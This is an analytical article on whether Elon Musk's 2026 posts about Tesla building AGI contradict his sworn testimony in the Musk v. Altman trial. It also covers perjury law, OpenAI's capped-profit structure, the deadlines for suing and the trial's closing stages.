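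Around this time he was also telling investors not to compare Tesla with companies that make generative AI. Tesla worked on real-world AI, which he considered much harder than the large language models behind chatbots. Hetzner thought Musk's motive was financial, because investors were paying high prices for AI companies and Musk wanted them to see Tesla as one. The engineers' moves suggest that the two fields had more in common than Musk acknowledged, since people who had worked on Tesla's software were useful to a company that made a chatbot.

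Musk distinguished Tesla's AI from xAI's most sharply in September 2024. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Tesla was discussing a deal to share revenue with xAI in return for using its models. Musk denied it on X, writing that there was "no need to license anything from xAI". According to Electrek's *Musk confirms xAI-Tesla joint ‘Digital Optimus’ project* (2026), he also argued that Tesla's system was "vastly larger" than any language model and that xAI's models were too large to run on the computers in Tesla's cars. These two claims are consistent only if he was measuring different things, perhaps the amount of video that Tesla's software takes in and the size of xAI's models.

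Electrek argues that keeping the companies apart this way helped Musk legally, because Tesla shareholders had sued him three months earlier for founding a competitor. That is plausible, but he was already calling Tesla's work "real-world AI" long before the lawsuit, so he didn't invent the distinction for it.

xAI's executives later blurred the division themselves. In January 2026 they told investors that xAI's goal was to develop AI that could power robots like Optimus. If real-world AI was Tesla's job, Optimus should have been the last thing on xAI's list.

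### His forecasts of when AGI would arrive

Over these two years, Musk's reported forecasts were about xAI or AI in general and no longer mentioned Tesla. Molla (2026) collected several in *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI*, and The Decoder (2023) reported an earlier one from the launch of xAI.

| Date | Forecast | Time ahead | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | It is realistic to expect AGI by 2029 | About six years | The Decoder |
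| April 2024 | AGI within two years | Two years | Molla |
| October 2025 | A 10 percent chance that xAI's Grok 5 becomes the first AGI | No date | Molla |
| December 2025 | xAI could reach AGI as early as 2026 | About a year | Molla |
| March 2026 | Tesla will be one of the companies to make AGI | No date | Molla |

Electrek gives Musk's 2024 forecast as AGI by 2025, and describes a pattern in which he makes a prediction, misses it and pushes the date back. The change from 2025 to 2026 fits that pattern, but in his previous revision, between July 2023 and April 2024, he moved the date about three years earlier, when AI was improving quickly and many researchers were also shortening their forecasts.

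The forecasts are also hard to compare because Musk doesn't use the term "AGI" consistently. According to Molla, he typically means AI that is smarter than the smartest human, which is a much higher standard than matching an ordinary person. Nothing in a Tesla came near that standard in 2023, when he wrote about a "mini AGI" for the car.

Musk's confidence in xAI was also more recent than the company's founding goal of building AGI. He wrote that xAI had a chance of reaching AGI with Grok 5 and that he had "never thought that before", according to Webull's *Elon Musk Thinks xAI Can Achieve AGI With Grok 5*. By early 2026 he was declaring that "we have entered the Singularity", a term for the point at which AI starts to improve faster than people can follow.

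### The post of 4 March 2026

Early on 4 March 2026, Musk wrote on X that Tesla "will be one of the companies to make AGI" and that, "in humanoid/atom-shaping form", it would probably get there before anyone else. OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about the post in court eight weeks later.

"Humanoid" refers to Optimus. "Atom-shaping" is Musk's own expression. It distinguishes machines that do physical work, such as welding a car door, from software that only handles information, such as a chatbot that writes welding instructions. In *Elon Musk*, Kollmann (2026) reads the phrase as covering both Optimus and factory automation, including machines that assemble, weld and handle objects with human dexterity.

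The sentence contains two forecasts, and the second is easier to fulfil. Tesla could be the first to make AGI in a humanoid body even if another company, such as OpenAI or Google, had reached AGI in software years earlier. Tesla might not even have to develop the intelligence itself. If xAI supplied the model for Optimus, as its executives had told investors it would, Musk could still say that Tesla had made AGI in humanoid form, though many people would say that xAI had made the AGI and Tesla had built the robot.

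The first forecast is harder to reconcile with his testimony. A company can't be "one of the companies to make AGI" by accident, so readers of the post would have assumed that Tesla was working on it or soon would be. But Musk didn't quite say so. He named no team, budget or date, and without a date the prediction can't be proven wrong, unlike his yearly promises about self-driving.

Molla called it Musk's most explicit statement tying AGI to Tesla instead of xAI. That is fair for full AGI, but the "mini AGI" post of December 2023 was more explicit about what Tesla was doing at the time.

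### How investors and critics took it

Tesla's shares closed at $392.43 on the Tuesday, down 2.98 percent. *Elon Musk Says Tesla Will Be One Of The Companies To Develop* (Shaikh, 2026) reports that they were up 1.20 percent, at $397.15, before trading opened on the Wednesday. The cover of Tesla's *Annual Report on Form 10-K for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026) lists about 3.75 billion shares outstanding in late January, so the rise was worth nearly $18 billion on paper.

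There is little reason to credit the post with the rise in Tesla's shares. The gain recovered only about two fifths of what they had lost the day before, and movements of 1 percent are routine for Tesla. A reader commenting on Electrek's article pointed to a new "buy" rating from Bank of America, which would be a more ordinary reason for a rise. Investors had also heard bigger claims from Musk. He had recently said that Optimus could become the first von Neumann probe, a hypothetical machine that copies itself from materials it finds on other planets, and he had pitched the robot as a source of up to $30 trillion in revenue a year.

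Electrek called the post a "desperate attempt to attach Tesla to the AI bubble" and wrote that Tesla's Optimus robot couldn't reliably serve popcorn. Tesla had delivered 1.63 million vehicles in 2025, 9 percent fewer than the year before, and its annual revenue had fallen for the first time, but its market value was still around $1.5 trillion. Electrek's Fred Lambert argued that only a belief in Tesla as an AI and robotics company could support that price, so Musk had to maintain that belief.

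Lambert's claim that Musk has been wrong about AI "every single time" is overstated. Much of his evidence concerns self-driving deadlines, which Musk did miss repeatedly. Some of the AGI statements, such as the one about the car having a mind, are too vague to be right or wrong. But Musk's record is a good reason not to rely on the March post to predict what Tesla would achieve.

Molla made the simpler objection that neither Tesla's driving software nor Optimus showed anything resembling general intelligence. Ekpotu was more sympathetic and set out the case made by Tesla's supporters. Tesla's cars have collected billions of miles of driving data, and the company has spent heavily on computing for AI and designs both the software and the machines it runs. These advantages help in building robots, but they help with AGI only if general intelligence can grow out of learning to move through the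 physical world, an idea Musk raised in his January 2022 tweet.

### The recruiting post of 11 March 2026

A week later, Musk reportedly invited engineers to apply to Tesla if they wanted to work on "real-world AGI" and to xAI for "digital-world AGI". If he did, this is his most important public statement about Tesla and AGI, because companies recruit for work they are doing or about to start. He would have made it seven weeks before testifying that Tesla was not pursuing AGI.

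The evidence for the post is thin. The only detailed account is *Musk Recruits for AGI at Tesla & xAI* (2026), published by Basenor, a company that sells accessories to Tesla owners. Basenor says the post went up at 18:19 UTC, was a single sentence, and had more than 2.5 million views within hours. It cites Musk's X account as its direct source. No established news outlet appears to have covered the post.

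Basenor is unlikely to have invented a post in that much detail, but the wording may not be exact. The same article misquotes Musk's 4 March post as saying Tesla will probably be the first "to achieve AGI" in humanoid form, when he wrote "to make it". That error is harmless, but a similar one here would matter, because the question is whether Musk wrote "AGI" or "AI" after "real-world". Basenor uses "AGI" in its headline and throughout the article, so it probably copied the term correctly.

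Musk had good reason to recruit, at least for xAI. By mid-March only two of its co-founders remained besides him, and he had admitted that the company "wasn't built right" and was rebuilding it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). The term AGI also appeals to the engineers he wanted, many of whom could choose between several laboratories that were openly trying to build it. This makes it more likely that he wrote the post, but less clear that "real-world AGI" meant a new project at Tesla. An engineer who answered it might have joined the teams already working on FSD or Optimus.

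The same day, Musk announced Digital Optimus, a project in which xAI's Grok would direct a Tesla-built AI that operates a computer, according to Reuters' *Musk unveils joint Tesla-xAI project ‘Macrohard’, eyes software disruption* (2026). Electrek concluded that because the reasoning would be done at xAI, Tesla was not making AGI but was "a customer of xAI". That is a fair description of Digital Optimus, but it doesn't settle who would supply the intelligence for the physical Optimus, which was the subject of the 4 March post.

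### What Tesla told investors in its filings

Musk wrote most of these statements in a sentence or two on X, several as replies to other users. Tesla prepares its annual report and quarterly updates much more carefully, because regulators and shareholders can hold the company legally responsible for their contents.

In its annual report for 2025, Tesla describes itself as focused on "bringing artificial intelligence (‘AI’) into the real world", as quoted on parametb's *Tesla, Inc. (TSLA)*, a page of extracts from the filing. Tesla says it does this through FSD and its Robotaxi service, and is also working to develop and sell AI robots, including Optimus. This description of products fits Musk's testimony better than what he had posted in March.

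Tesla used similar language in the results it released in January 2026, calling 2025 a critical year in its move from "a hardware-centric business to a physical AI company", as quoted in Energy-Storage.news' *Tesla energy storage deployments jumped in ‘crucial AI transformation year’* (2026). In its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), published in April, Tesla told shareholders it was excited about progress on FSD, the growth of Robotaxi and the coming mass production of Optimus, and gave its mission as "Amazing Abundance".

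Tesla announced in January that it was investing in xAI. The two companies had signed a framework agreement to explore working together on bringing digital AI into the physical world at scale, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026). As in the recruiting post, xAI would handle the digital side and Tesla the physical one. The main difference is that Tesla wrote "AI" where Musk, six weeks later, reportedly wrote "AGI". He may have been giving a grander name to work that Tesla was already doing. That would make his testimony easier to defend as a description of Tesla's research, but it would also mean that he had used the word loosely with the investors and engineers who read his posts.

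## What Musk said under oath about Tesla, 29 and 30 April 2026

Musk took the stand on 28 April and testified over three days. He first spoke about Tesla and AGI on 29 April, under questioning from his own side. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, took up the subject when cross-examination began later that day, and Musk repeated his answer on redirect on 30 April.

Musk's exact words are hard to confirm. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026) lists 4 May as the first day of public audio, and Musk had left the stand by then. The published quotations come from reporters who were writing as he spoke, and much of what they published is paraphrase.

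### Direct examination

Robertson (2026), in live posts for The Verge, gives the fullest account of Musk's 29 April testimony about Tesla. After questioning Musk about his donations to OpenAI, his lawyer, Steven Molo, turned to how far Musk's own companies competed with it. Musk said Tesla was "not directly competitive with OpenAI" because it was pursuing "real-world AI" for driving, which he described as "literally just trying to make the car drive from A to B safely." He said Tesla "is not pursuing AGI." He called xAI "technically competitive but much smaller than OpenAI" and said it was pursuing AGI.

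Molo had a good reason to ask first. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in March that the jury could hear about Musk's competing interests, so the subject would come up anyway, and an awkward fact usually sounds better when a witness explains it to a friendly lawyer. But a flat denial risked giving Savitt a claim to test.

"Not directly competitive" fairly describes the two companies' products in 2026, when Tesla sold cars and driving software and OpenAI sold neither, but it poorly describes their earlier relationship. Legum notes that Musk cited a conflict with Tesla's AI work when he left OpenAI's board in 2018. Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified on 13 May about the staff meeting at which Musk announced his departure. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the meeting left Achiam worried that Musk would compete with OpenAI for the same engineers and that he "wanted to race towards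 AGI". Achiam said so in front of the staff, and Musk called him a jackass. Musk's lawyer pointed out that Achiam has a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million, but Achiam's account is consistent with Brockman's and with Musk's emails from that winter.

Tesla and OpenAI competed most directly in hiring. On direct examination Musk acknowledged that Andrej Karpathy had moved from OpenAI to Tesla and said he couldn't recall whether anyone else had. He maintained that Karpathy was leaving anyway. Brockman contradicted this the following week, testifying that Musk had come to him with "an apology and a confession", Electrek reports. Savitt also showed an email Musk sent while on OpenAI's board, telling people at Neuralink that he had no problem with their pitching jobs to OpenAI's staff, and Musk said, "It's a free country."

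Musk's remark about driving from A to B is the weakest part of his direct testimony, though it has attracted much less attention than his line about AGI. Tesla's annual report, filed three months earlier, lists robots as well as cars among the products of its AI work. If Musk was describing all of Tesla's AI work, "literally just" was wrong. But he may have meant only the driving software, which is consistent with Robertson's summary.

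### Cross-examination

Savitt opened with Musk's claims about how little his businesses competed with OpenAI. He showed the 4 March post in which Musk had written that Tesla would be one of the companies to make AGI. According to Robertson's paraphrase, Musk answered that Tesla would probably make AGI in the long term but wasn't doing so now.

Musk stood by the prediction in his post about Tesla and denied only that the work was under way. He was willing to play down other messages that day. When Savitt showed him the 2016 email about OpenAI's nonprofit status, he called it speculation.

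Savitt then moved on to the $1 billion that Musk had once promised OpenAI, but he returned to Tesla several times. He used Musk's deposition testimony about merging Tesla and OpenAI, then Karpathy's email about attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and later the email to Gabe Newell. The emails and merger talks were about eight years old. They showed that Musk had once wanted Tesla to pursue artificial general intelligence, which made his denial look convenient, but they couldn't establish what Tesla was doing in April 2026.

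Lopatto and Robertson's live coverage includes no question about the 11 March post in which Musk reportedly recruited engineers for "real-world AGI" at Tesla. Savitt may not have known about the post, or may not have been able to authenticate it. It would have been a much better exhibit than the emails, because it was seven weeks old and concerned people Tesla wanted to hire.

### Redirect examination and the robots

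On 30 April Molo gave Musk another chance to explain, and Musk repeated that Tesla wasn't currently working on AGI, despite the post. Lopatto and Robertson describe him as more subdued than the day before and say he answered with a plain yes or no much more often, so it is hard to dismiss the answer as something he blurted out in an argument. He testified for roughly two hours that day, according to Slashdot's *Musk Concludes Testimony At OpenAI Trial*, which quotes CNBC.

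Musk did not mention Optimus in any of these answers, as reported, although the post on the screen referred to AGI in "humanoid" form. He did talk about robots on both days. When Savitt brought up Musk's phrase "AI-enabled robot army" while asking about the proposed merger, Musk interrupted to say that he hadn't meant it in a military sense. Molo returned to the phrase on redirect. Musk said that his companies made no weapons, and that he had meant that anyone who built a lot of robots would have to keep them from turning into "a Terminator situation".

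The jury therefore knew that Tesla had plans for large numbers of intelligent robots. But it apparently never heard whether Musk counted the work on those robots as AGI research, which was the most useful follow-up question either lawyer could have asked. If Musk had said yes, he would have contradicted his denial that Tesla was pursuing AGI, and if he had said no, he would have had to explain how Tesla could be first to put AGI in a humanoid body when its humanoid programme had nothing to do with AGI.

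### xAI's standing as a competitor

Musk was just as modest about xAI, which he said on direct examination had "a few hundred people compared to several thousand for OpenAI". On cross-examination he said it was one of several companies working towards AGI and probably wouldn't get there first. On redirect he ranked it as the smallest of the AI companies, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers. The previous December, he had reportedly said xAI could reach AGI as early as 2026.

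xAI looks perhaps a tenth of OpenAI's size by staff numbers, but it was much closer in value. SpaceX's purchase in February valued xAI at $250 billion, Electrek reports, or about 29 percent of OpenAI's $852 billion. Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller, so that price is a weak guide to what an outsider would have paid.

There is decent evidence that xAI was struggling. According to Electrek, all 11 of Musk's co-founders had left by late March, along with more than 80 researchers and engineers. A week after Musk testified, Anthropic announced that it would use the whole capacity of Colossus 1, the data centre Musk had built for xAI. His account of xAI as well behind the leaders helped him in court, but it was probably more accurate than his forecasts had been.

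Savitt had stronger grounds for questioning Musk about xAI, a small competitor of OpenAI, than about Tesla. He asked whether xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one, and OpenAI's terms of service forbid using its models this way. Musk answered that AI companies generally distil each other's models. When pressed on whether that meant yes, he said, "Partly," according to *Under-Oath Elon Musk Seems to Run a Different Company* (2026), which relies on the New York Times. Savitt also asked why Musk had signed a public letter in 2023 calling for a pause in developing giant AI models without disclosing that he was about to incorporate xAI. Musk said it was just an open, non-binding letter that hundreds of others had signed.

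The quiet period before SpaceX's share sale limited what else the jury could learn from Musk about xAI's finances and plans.

### How the press accounts differ

Reporters agree that Musk denied Tesla is currently trying to build AGI, but they differ on whether he also denied having plans to do so. *Elon Musk Just Got Badly Humiliated in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes his testimony from direct examination. Electrek reports a different exchange, in which Musk gave a one-word answer to a question about concrete plans.

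| Account | Stage of questioning | What Musk reportedly said | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robertson | Direct, 29 April | "Tesla is not pursuing AGI" | Quotation |
| Robertson | Cross, 29 April | Tesla isn't making AGI right now but will probably achieve it in the long term | Paraphrase |
| Lopatto and Robertson | Redirect, 30 April | Tesla isn't currently working on AGI | Paraphrase |
| Wilkins | Not stated | "Tesla is not pursuing AGI" | Quotation |
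| Electrek | Not stated | "No", when asked whether Tesla has any concrete plans to pursue AGI | One-word quotation, question paraphrased |
| *Under-Oath Elon Musk Seems to Run a Different Company*, citing the New York Times | Cross | Tesla has no plans to pursue AGI | Paraphrase |

"No plans" is a stronger claim than "not right now", because a company can plan to do something next year without working on it today. It is also harder to reconcile with Musk's statement that Tesla would probably get to AGI eventually.

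Both versions could be accurate. Savitt may have asked first about plans, got a "no", and then shown the post, at which point Musk added the part about the long term. The live posts condense a rapid exchange into a few sentences and could easily have left out a one-word answer. That order is a guess, though, and Electrek may have been working from the New York Times, in which case there is only one source for "no plans". Only Electrek uses the word "concrete", which makes the denial narrower, because someone with a vague intention to build AGI could truthfully say he had no concrete plans.

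Electrek's wording also changes within the article. It first reports Musk as saying that Tesla has no concrete plans, then that it has no plans, and finally that it "won't" build AGI. Nothing in the reported testimony supports the last version, and Robertson reports that Musk predicted the opposite.

### Whether the testimony contradicts the March post

Electrek and Wilkins both say that Musk's testimony contradicts his March post. Wilkins calls the contradiction direct and writes that the exhibit put Musk's "lies" into the judicial record. The case for this view is mostly about incentives. An AGI programme made Tesla more attractive to the potential investors and employees Musk was addressing in March, but it made him look worse to the jurors in April, who had heard that he was suing a competitor.

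Savitt also confronted Musk with a 2023 post in which he wrote that he had donated about $100 million to OpenAI. Musk conceded that in monetary terms he had given $38 million. He almost certainly knew that people check his posts. On 4 March, the day he wrote about Tesla and AGI, he was testifying in San Francisco in a securities lawsuit over his tweets about buying Twitter, according to Daily Journal's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk testifies in suit over his tweets* (2026).

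The donation post, however, was about a past payment that the bank records could disprove, while the AGI post was about the future. Electrek and Wilkins also omit Musk's answer that Tesla would probably achieve AGI in the long term. In that answer he repeated to the jury what he had told investors, which counts against the view that he told them opposite things.

Musk explained that the post was a forecast, while his testimony described the present. The post's wording supports this, since he wrote that Tesla "will be" one of the companies to make AGI, which he could expect even if Tesla had not started working on it. His explanation also fits his testimony on 30 April about another post. Savitt read him a line about AI and robots bringing "sustainable abundance for all" and asked whether it was accurate. Musk replied that there were many possible futures, and he agreed that he promotes xAI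 with that sort of message "aspirationally".

This doesn't explain how Tesla would reach AGI. AGI is about the hardest thing any technology company is attempting, and several with far larger research staffs were already spending heavily on it. It is strange to expect to be "probably the first" to develop any form of it while doing nothing towards it. The recruiting post is a bigger problem for this explanation. If Musk was asking engineers on 11 March to work on real-world AGI at Tesla, he was describing work that Tesla was already hiring for.

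Electrek pointed out when the March post appeared that Tesla could end up with AGI without pursuing it if xAI supplied the intelligence for Optimus. That would make the post and the testimony consistent. But Tesla would then be building the hardware for OpenAI's competitor, in which it had invested $2 billion in January, so "not directly competitive," as Musk also told the jury, would be only technically true.

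Musk may also have meant different things by AGI on the two occasions. According to Molla, he usually means AI smarter than the smartest human. He could say that a very capable robot would count as AGI in "atom-shaping form" even if nobody at Tesla was working on AI that smart. A difference in meaning best explains the recruiting post if "real-world AGI" was only a grander name for the "real-world AI" he described in court.

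Musk didn't say that he had meant something different by "AGI", though he had two good opportunities. It would have been the natural defence when he was shown the post, and his own lawyer raised the subject again the next day, after he had had a night to think about it. Both times he talked about timing. In Robertson's paraphrase, he uses the term in the same sense throughout a single answer, saying that Tesla isn't making AGI now but will probably achieve it. A paraphrase could have left out a qualification, but that probably didn't happen both times.

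Based on the testimony alone, Musk's explanation is the best of these. His denial is consistent with the 4 March post but much harder to reconcile with the recruiting post. Whether the recruiting post disproves his explanation depends on one word that only Basenor reports. If Musk wrote "real-world AGI" and meant it, Tesla was pursuing AGI in March, but if he was using the term as a slogan, the post doesn't contradict his testimony and he misled the people who read his posts.

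### Why this does not establish perjury

Electrek contrasts what Musk tells his followers with what he admits "when he's facing perjury charges". That wording is imprecise, because Musk was a witness in a civil case, not a criminal defendant, and perjury is much narrower than inconsistency.

Under the federal perjury statute, prosecutors must prove that a witness under oath willfully stated something material that he did not believe to be true, so a mistake or a change of mind is not perjury. A second statute, on false declarations in court proceedings, requires that he knew the statement was false. Either offence carries up to five years in prison.

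The post was not a sworn statement, so prosecutors would have to show that Musk's denial under oath was itself false. Under the false-declarations statute, if someone makes two sworn statements in federal proceedings that can't both be true, prosecutors don't have to prove which one is false. That rule doesn't apply when only one of the statements is under oath. Musk was also testifying in another federal courtroom on the day he posted, but he didn't make the claim about AGI in that testimony. If either statement was untrue, it could just as well have been the post, and exaggerating on social media isn't perjury, although it may raise securities law issues.

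Prosecutors would also have to deal with the vagueness of the term "AGI". Federal courts have thrown out perjury charges where the key word in a question had no settled meaning, because nobody could prove what the witness thought he was denying. AGI may well be such a word, and Musk could say he had in mind a demanding definition that nothing at Tesla came close to meeting.

The Supreme Court narrowed the offence further in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was asked at a bankruptcy hearing whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered truthfully that his company had once had one, but didn't mention that he had had one too. The Court overturned his conviction, holding that an answer that is literally true but misleading isn't perjury, and that it is the questioner's job to press for a better one. That rule would protect Musk's failure to mention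 Optimus, since nobody appears to have asked about it, but not the sentence "Tesla is not pursuing AGI", which is a direct assertion that is either true or false once AGI is defined.

Materiality would probably be the easiest part to prove. A statement is material if it could have influenced the decision, whether or not it did. Gonzalez Rogers had already written that Musk's credibility and financial incentives were directly at issue, and a second Musk company competing with OpenAI to build AGI would have been relevant to both.

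Musk's posts are only indirect evidence of what he believed on 29 April. Better evidence would have to come from inside Tesla: a team with AGI as its stated goal, a budget for one, or instructions from Musk to set one up. An investigator could start with the recruiting post, because if Tesla hired anyone in response to it, there would be job descriptions.

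## OpenAI's for-profit argument, Musk's reply and the verdict, April and May 2026

Savitt asked about Tesla as part of a wider argument that Musk was inconsistent. Musk was suing OpenAI for turning a charity into a business, and OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that he had tried to do the same in 2017 and had objected only after others succeeded without him.

OpenAI argued that Musk had backed a for-profit structure when he expected to control the company, and that he didn't object when he heard about the plans for a for-profit arm after leaving the board in 2018. It said that he therefore hadn't been deceived, and that he had waited too long to sue, filing in 2024, the year after he founded xAI.

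The 2017 plans mainly hurt Musk's credibility. What he learned between 2018 and 2021 mattered more, because it determined whether he had sued in time, and that question decided the case. Both had some relevance to the merits, since a donor who had attached strict conditions to his money would probably have complained when the charity broke them, but neither could settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

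### Musk's answers about the 2017 plans

Savitt had trouble getting Musk to say that he had been open to a for-profit arm. According to KTVU, Gonzalez Rogers pressed Musk several times to answer yes or no before he said yes. Savitt also repeatedly read to the jury from Musk's sworn deposition.

Musk dismissed his 2016 doubts about the nonprofit as speculation and said the initial control he wanted in 2017 was standard practice. His most important answer was that a for-profit arm broke no promise as long as it was "in service to the non-profit". Molo repeated this in his closing argument, telling the jury that Musk had never opposed a subsidiary that supported the charity.

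Musk's answer about control is partly fair, because people who provide most of a company's money often control it at first. But the board rules he proposed would have let him keep his majority for as long as he wanted, and Altman testified that Musk first suggested holding 90 percent of the equity. The answer also doesn't address OpenAI's point that Musk had wanted a for-profit in the first place.

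On redirect, Molo showed the jury a September 2017 email in which Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk testified that he kept funding OpenAI because of commitments like this one. The dates don't support his testimony very well, because his quarterly donations had stopped four months before the email and by then he was mainly paying the office rent.

Still, the 2017 talks did little to help OpenAI's case on the merits. They failed, and OpenAI stayed a nonprofit for the time being. A donor who proposes new terms and then withdraws them hasn't released the charity from any earlier terms.

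They did more damage to his credibility, especially alongside xAI. Sarah Eddy, who gave the first part of OpenAI's closing argument, asked why Musk had launched xAI as a for-profit if he really believed that AGI had to come from an open-source nonprofit. Musk had already agreed under cross-examination that for-profit AI companies, including xAI, create a safety risk. With the jury out of the room, Gonzalez Rogers called the whole trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was building a for-profit company in the same field, Law360 reported.

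### What Musk knew after he left the board

Zilis had kept Musk informed about OpenAI's fundraising in 2018. OpenAI's lawyers also relied on a term sheet from that year, a short summary of the terms for investing in the planned for-profit arm. Musk said he hadn't read it closely.

That was a poor answer in a case about a deadline, because the period for suing can start when someone should have known about a problem, even if he didn't. Musk also hardly needed it. The structure Altman proposed in 2018 capped investors' profits, and Musk's position was that a capped for-profit arm was not a breach, so he could have read the whole term sheet and still argued that he had nothing to sue over yet.

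On direct examination, Molo asked Musk why he hadn't sued in 2018. Musk said that OpenAI had not yet breached the trust, and that suspecting someone might steal your car is different from seeing it stolen. He gave the same reason for not suing in 2020. On redirect, he said that neither Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 nor its $2 billion investment in 2021 was a breach, because both went into a capped-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. He said the looting came with the $10 billion deal in 2023, and he objected to moving "a supermajority of the nonprofit's value" into a for-profit.

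The document hardest to reconcile with this timeline was a September 2020 tweet in which Musk wrote that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. According to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*, Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, repeatedly cited it to argue that Musk already knew enough to sue. Musk exaggerates on social media, so the tweet may have been a complaint rather than a conclusion. But Microsoft capturing OpenAI in 2020 seems little different from Microsoft looting it in 2023, and someone who believes the first has good reason to start asking questions. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also testified that Musk had never told him the investments broke any commitment.

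OpenAI denied the wrong Musk alleged, but also had to argue that he had known about it for years. Musk had to defend the 2019 and 2021 deals as harmless while attacking the company those deals had funded.

Musk had dropped his fraud claims before the trial, so he no longer had to prove that anyone had lied to him. That made OpenAI's point about deception less important. Deception still mattered for the deadline for suing, because Musk would have had a better excuse for suing late if OpenAI had hidden its plans.

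### How a profit cap works

According to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026), OpenAI told the court that it needed the capped-profit structure because an ordinary nonprofit couldn't raise enough money for large-scale AI development. Investors could make large profits, but only up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit.

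For example, a hypothetical investor who put in $10 million with a cap of 10 times the investment could receive at most $100 million.

| Value of the investor's share | Investor receives with the cap | Nonprofit receives with the cap | Investor receives without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |
| $100 million | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $900 million | $1 billion |

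The cap matters only once the company has done extremely well, but its effect is then very large and depends on the multiple. In March 2018, Altman was discussing a cap of 50 times the investment. At that level, a $1 billion investment could have returned $50 billion before the nonprofit received any surplus from it.

### Whether the cap answers OpenAI's argument

On the merits, Musk's distinction makes sense. A charity that sells investors a limited share of its profits keeps the rest for its mission. If it later lifts the limit, it gives up something valuable, and it's reasonable to ask what it got in return. Daniel Hemel, a law professor called by OpenAI, testified that large nonprofits commonly have for-profit affiliates. Musk had already accepted that, but complained that the affiliate had taken over. Molo compared it to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos,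 according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

OpenAI answered that its nonprofit now held about $200 billion in assets. Whether the nonprofit gained or lost by giving up the caps depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. If investors and employees could together collect up to $1 trillion under their caps, again an invented figure, the nonprofit would own only what was left. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, it would get nothing under the caps, but its actual 26 percent stake would be worth about $222 billion. At $3 trillion, it would get $2 trillion under the caps and $780 billion from its stake. The two arrangements would be worth the same to the nonprofit if OpenAI were worth about $1.35 trillion.

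So the nonprofit could be very rich today, as OpenAI argued, and still have given away most of its future wealth, as Musk argued. Both sides seemed to expect AGI to be worth many trillions of dollars, and anyone who expects that should take Musk's claim seriously.

The profit cap doesn't refute the charge that Musk was inconsistent. The reported terms of the company he negotiated for in 2017 include no cap, and he then proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, which doesn't limit its shareholders' profits. If a cap separates an acceptable for-profit from a looted charity, he should have asked for one when he was designing the company.

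The profit cap may also have been removed too late to explain Musk's lawsuit. Daily Journal reports that the 2023 deal removed it, which would help explain why Musk treated that deal as the breach. But KTVU reports that Molo, while questioning Brockman, linked uncapped profits to the public benefit corporation that OpenAI became in 2025. Musk sued in federal court in August 2024, so if the cap was still in place until 2025, its removal can't have prompted the suit, and he needed some other reason to call the 2023 deal a breach.

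Local News Matters describes the 2023 agreement as giving Microsoft valuable rights to OpenAI's technology and a greater share of its profits. According to Law360, Musk's lawyers said the deal gave Microsoft a larger stake that grew by 20 percent a year. A stake in a company can't grow like that for long, so the figure may refer to the profit cap. A cap that rises by 20 percent a year doubles in about four years, so it limits profits less the later they arrive. If the figure does refer to the cap, the 2023 deal weakened the cap and the 2025 reorganisation removed it, which would reconcile the two accounts, but this is a guess.

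### The deadlines for suing

A statute of limitations is the legal deadline for bringing a claim. It is meant to make people sue while memories are fresh and documents still exist, and to let others stop worrying about old disputes. Gonzalez Rogers told the jury to apply a three-year limit to breach of charitable trust and a two-year limit to unjust enrichment. The deadline for suing Microsoft fell on a different date because Musk didn't add the company to the case until November 2024.

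| Claim | Defendants | Limit | Date Musk sued | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | 3 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | 2 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | 3 years | 14 November 2024 | 14 November 2021 |

The American Bazaar gives the same three cut-off dates. A claim was too late if Musk knew, or should have known, before the relevant date that he had it. Local News Matters describes the consequence as "swift and absolute", because a late claim is out of the case however strong it is.

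If the jurors accepted Musk's timeline, he had sued well within all three time limits. Microsoft's $10 billion investment came in January 2023. Law360 reports that Musk claimed to have realised what was happening in late 2022, which would also have been recent enough.

OpenAI had tried twice to win on this point without a trial. In October 2025 it asked for summary judgment, a ruling that the undisputed facts already decided the case (OpenAI, 2025). Daily Journal reports that Gonzalez Rogers refused both that request and an earlier motion to dismiss because the two sides disagreed about when Musk had discovered the alleged breach, a question she left for the jury.

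### Closing arguments and the verdict

In closing arguments on 14 May, Molo called the 2023 deal "a horse of a different color". Eddy argued that any charitable trust between Musk and OpenAI had ended in September 2020, when his contributions stopped. The defence also said that OpenAI had spent his donations years before the cut-off dates. If so, OpenAI could not have misused them in 2023. Musk's side could reply that a charity's duties don't end when it spends a gift, particularly if it used the gift to build something valuable.

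Molo also told the jury that Musk's side wasn't asking for money, although the judge had told him two weeks earlier not to say so. She had ruled that Musk could either drop the case or proceed on the understanding that any damages would go to him, whatever he then did with them. During the break she told Molo to retract the statement or give up the claim for billions of dollars. He apologised, and she told the jurors that Musk was seeking damages but they would not have to decide the amount.

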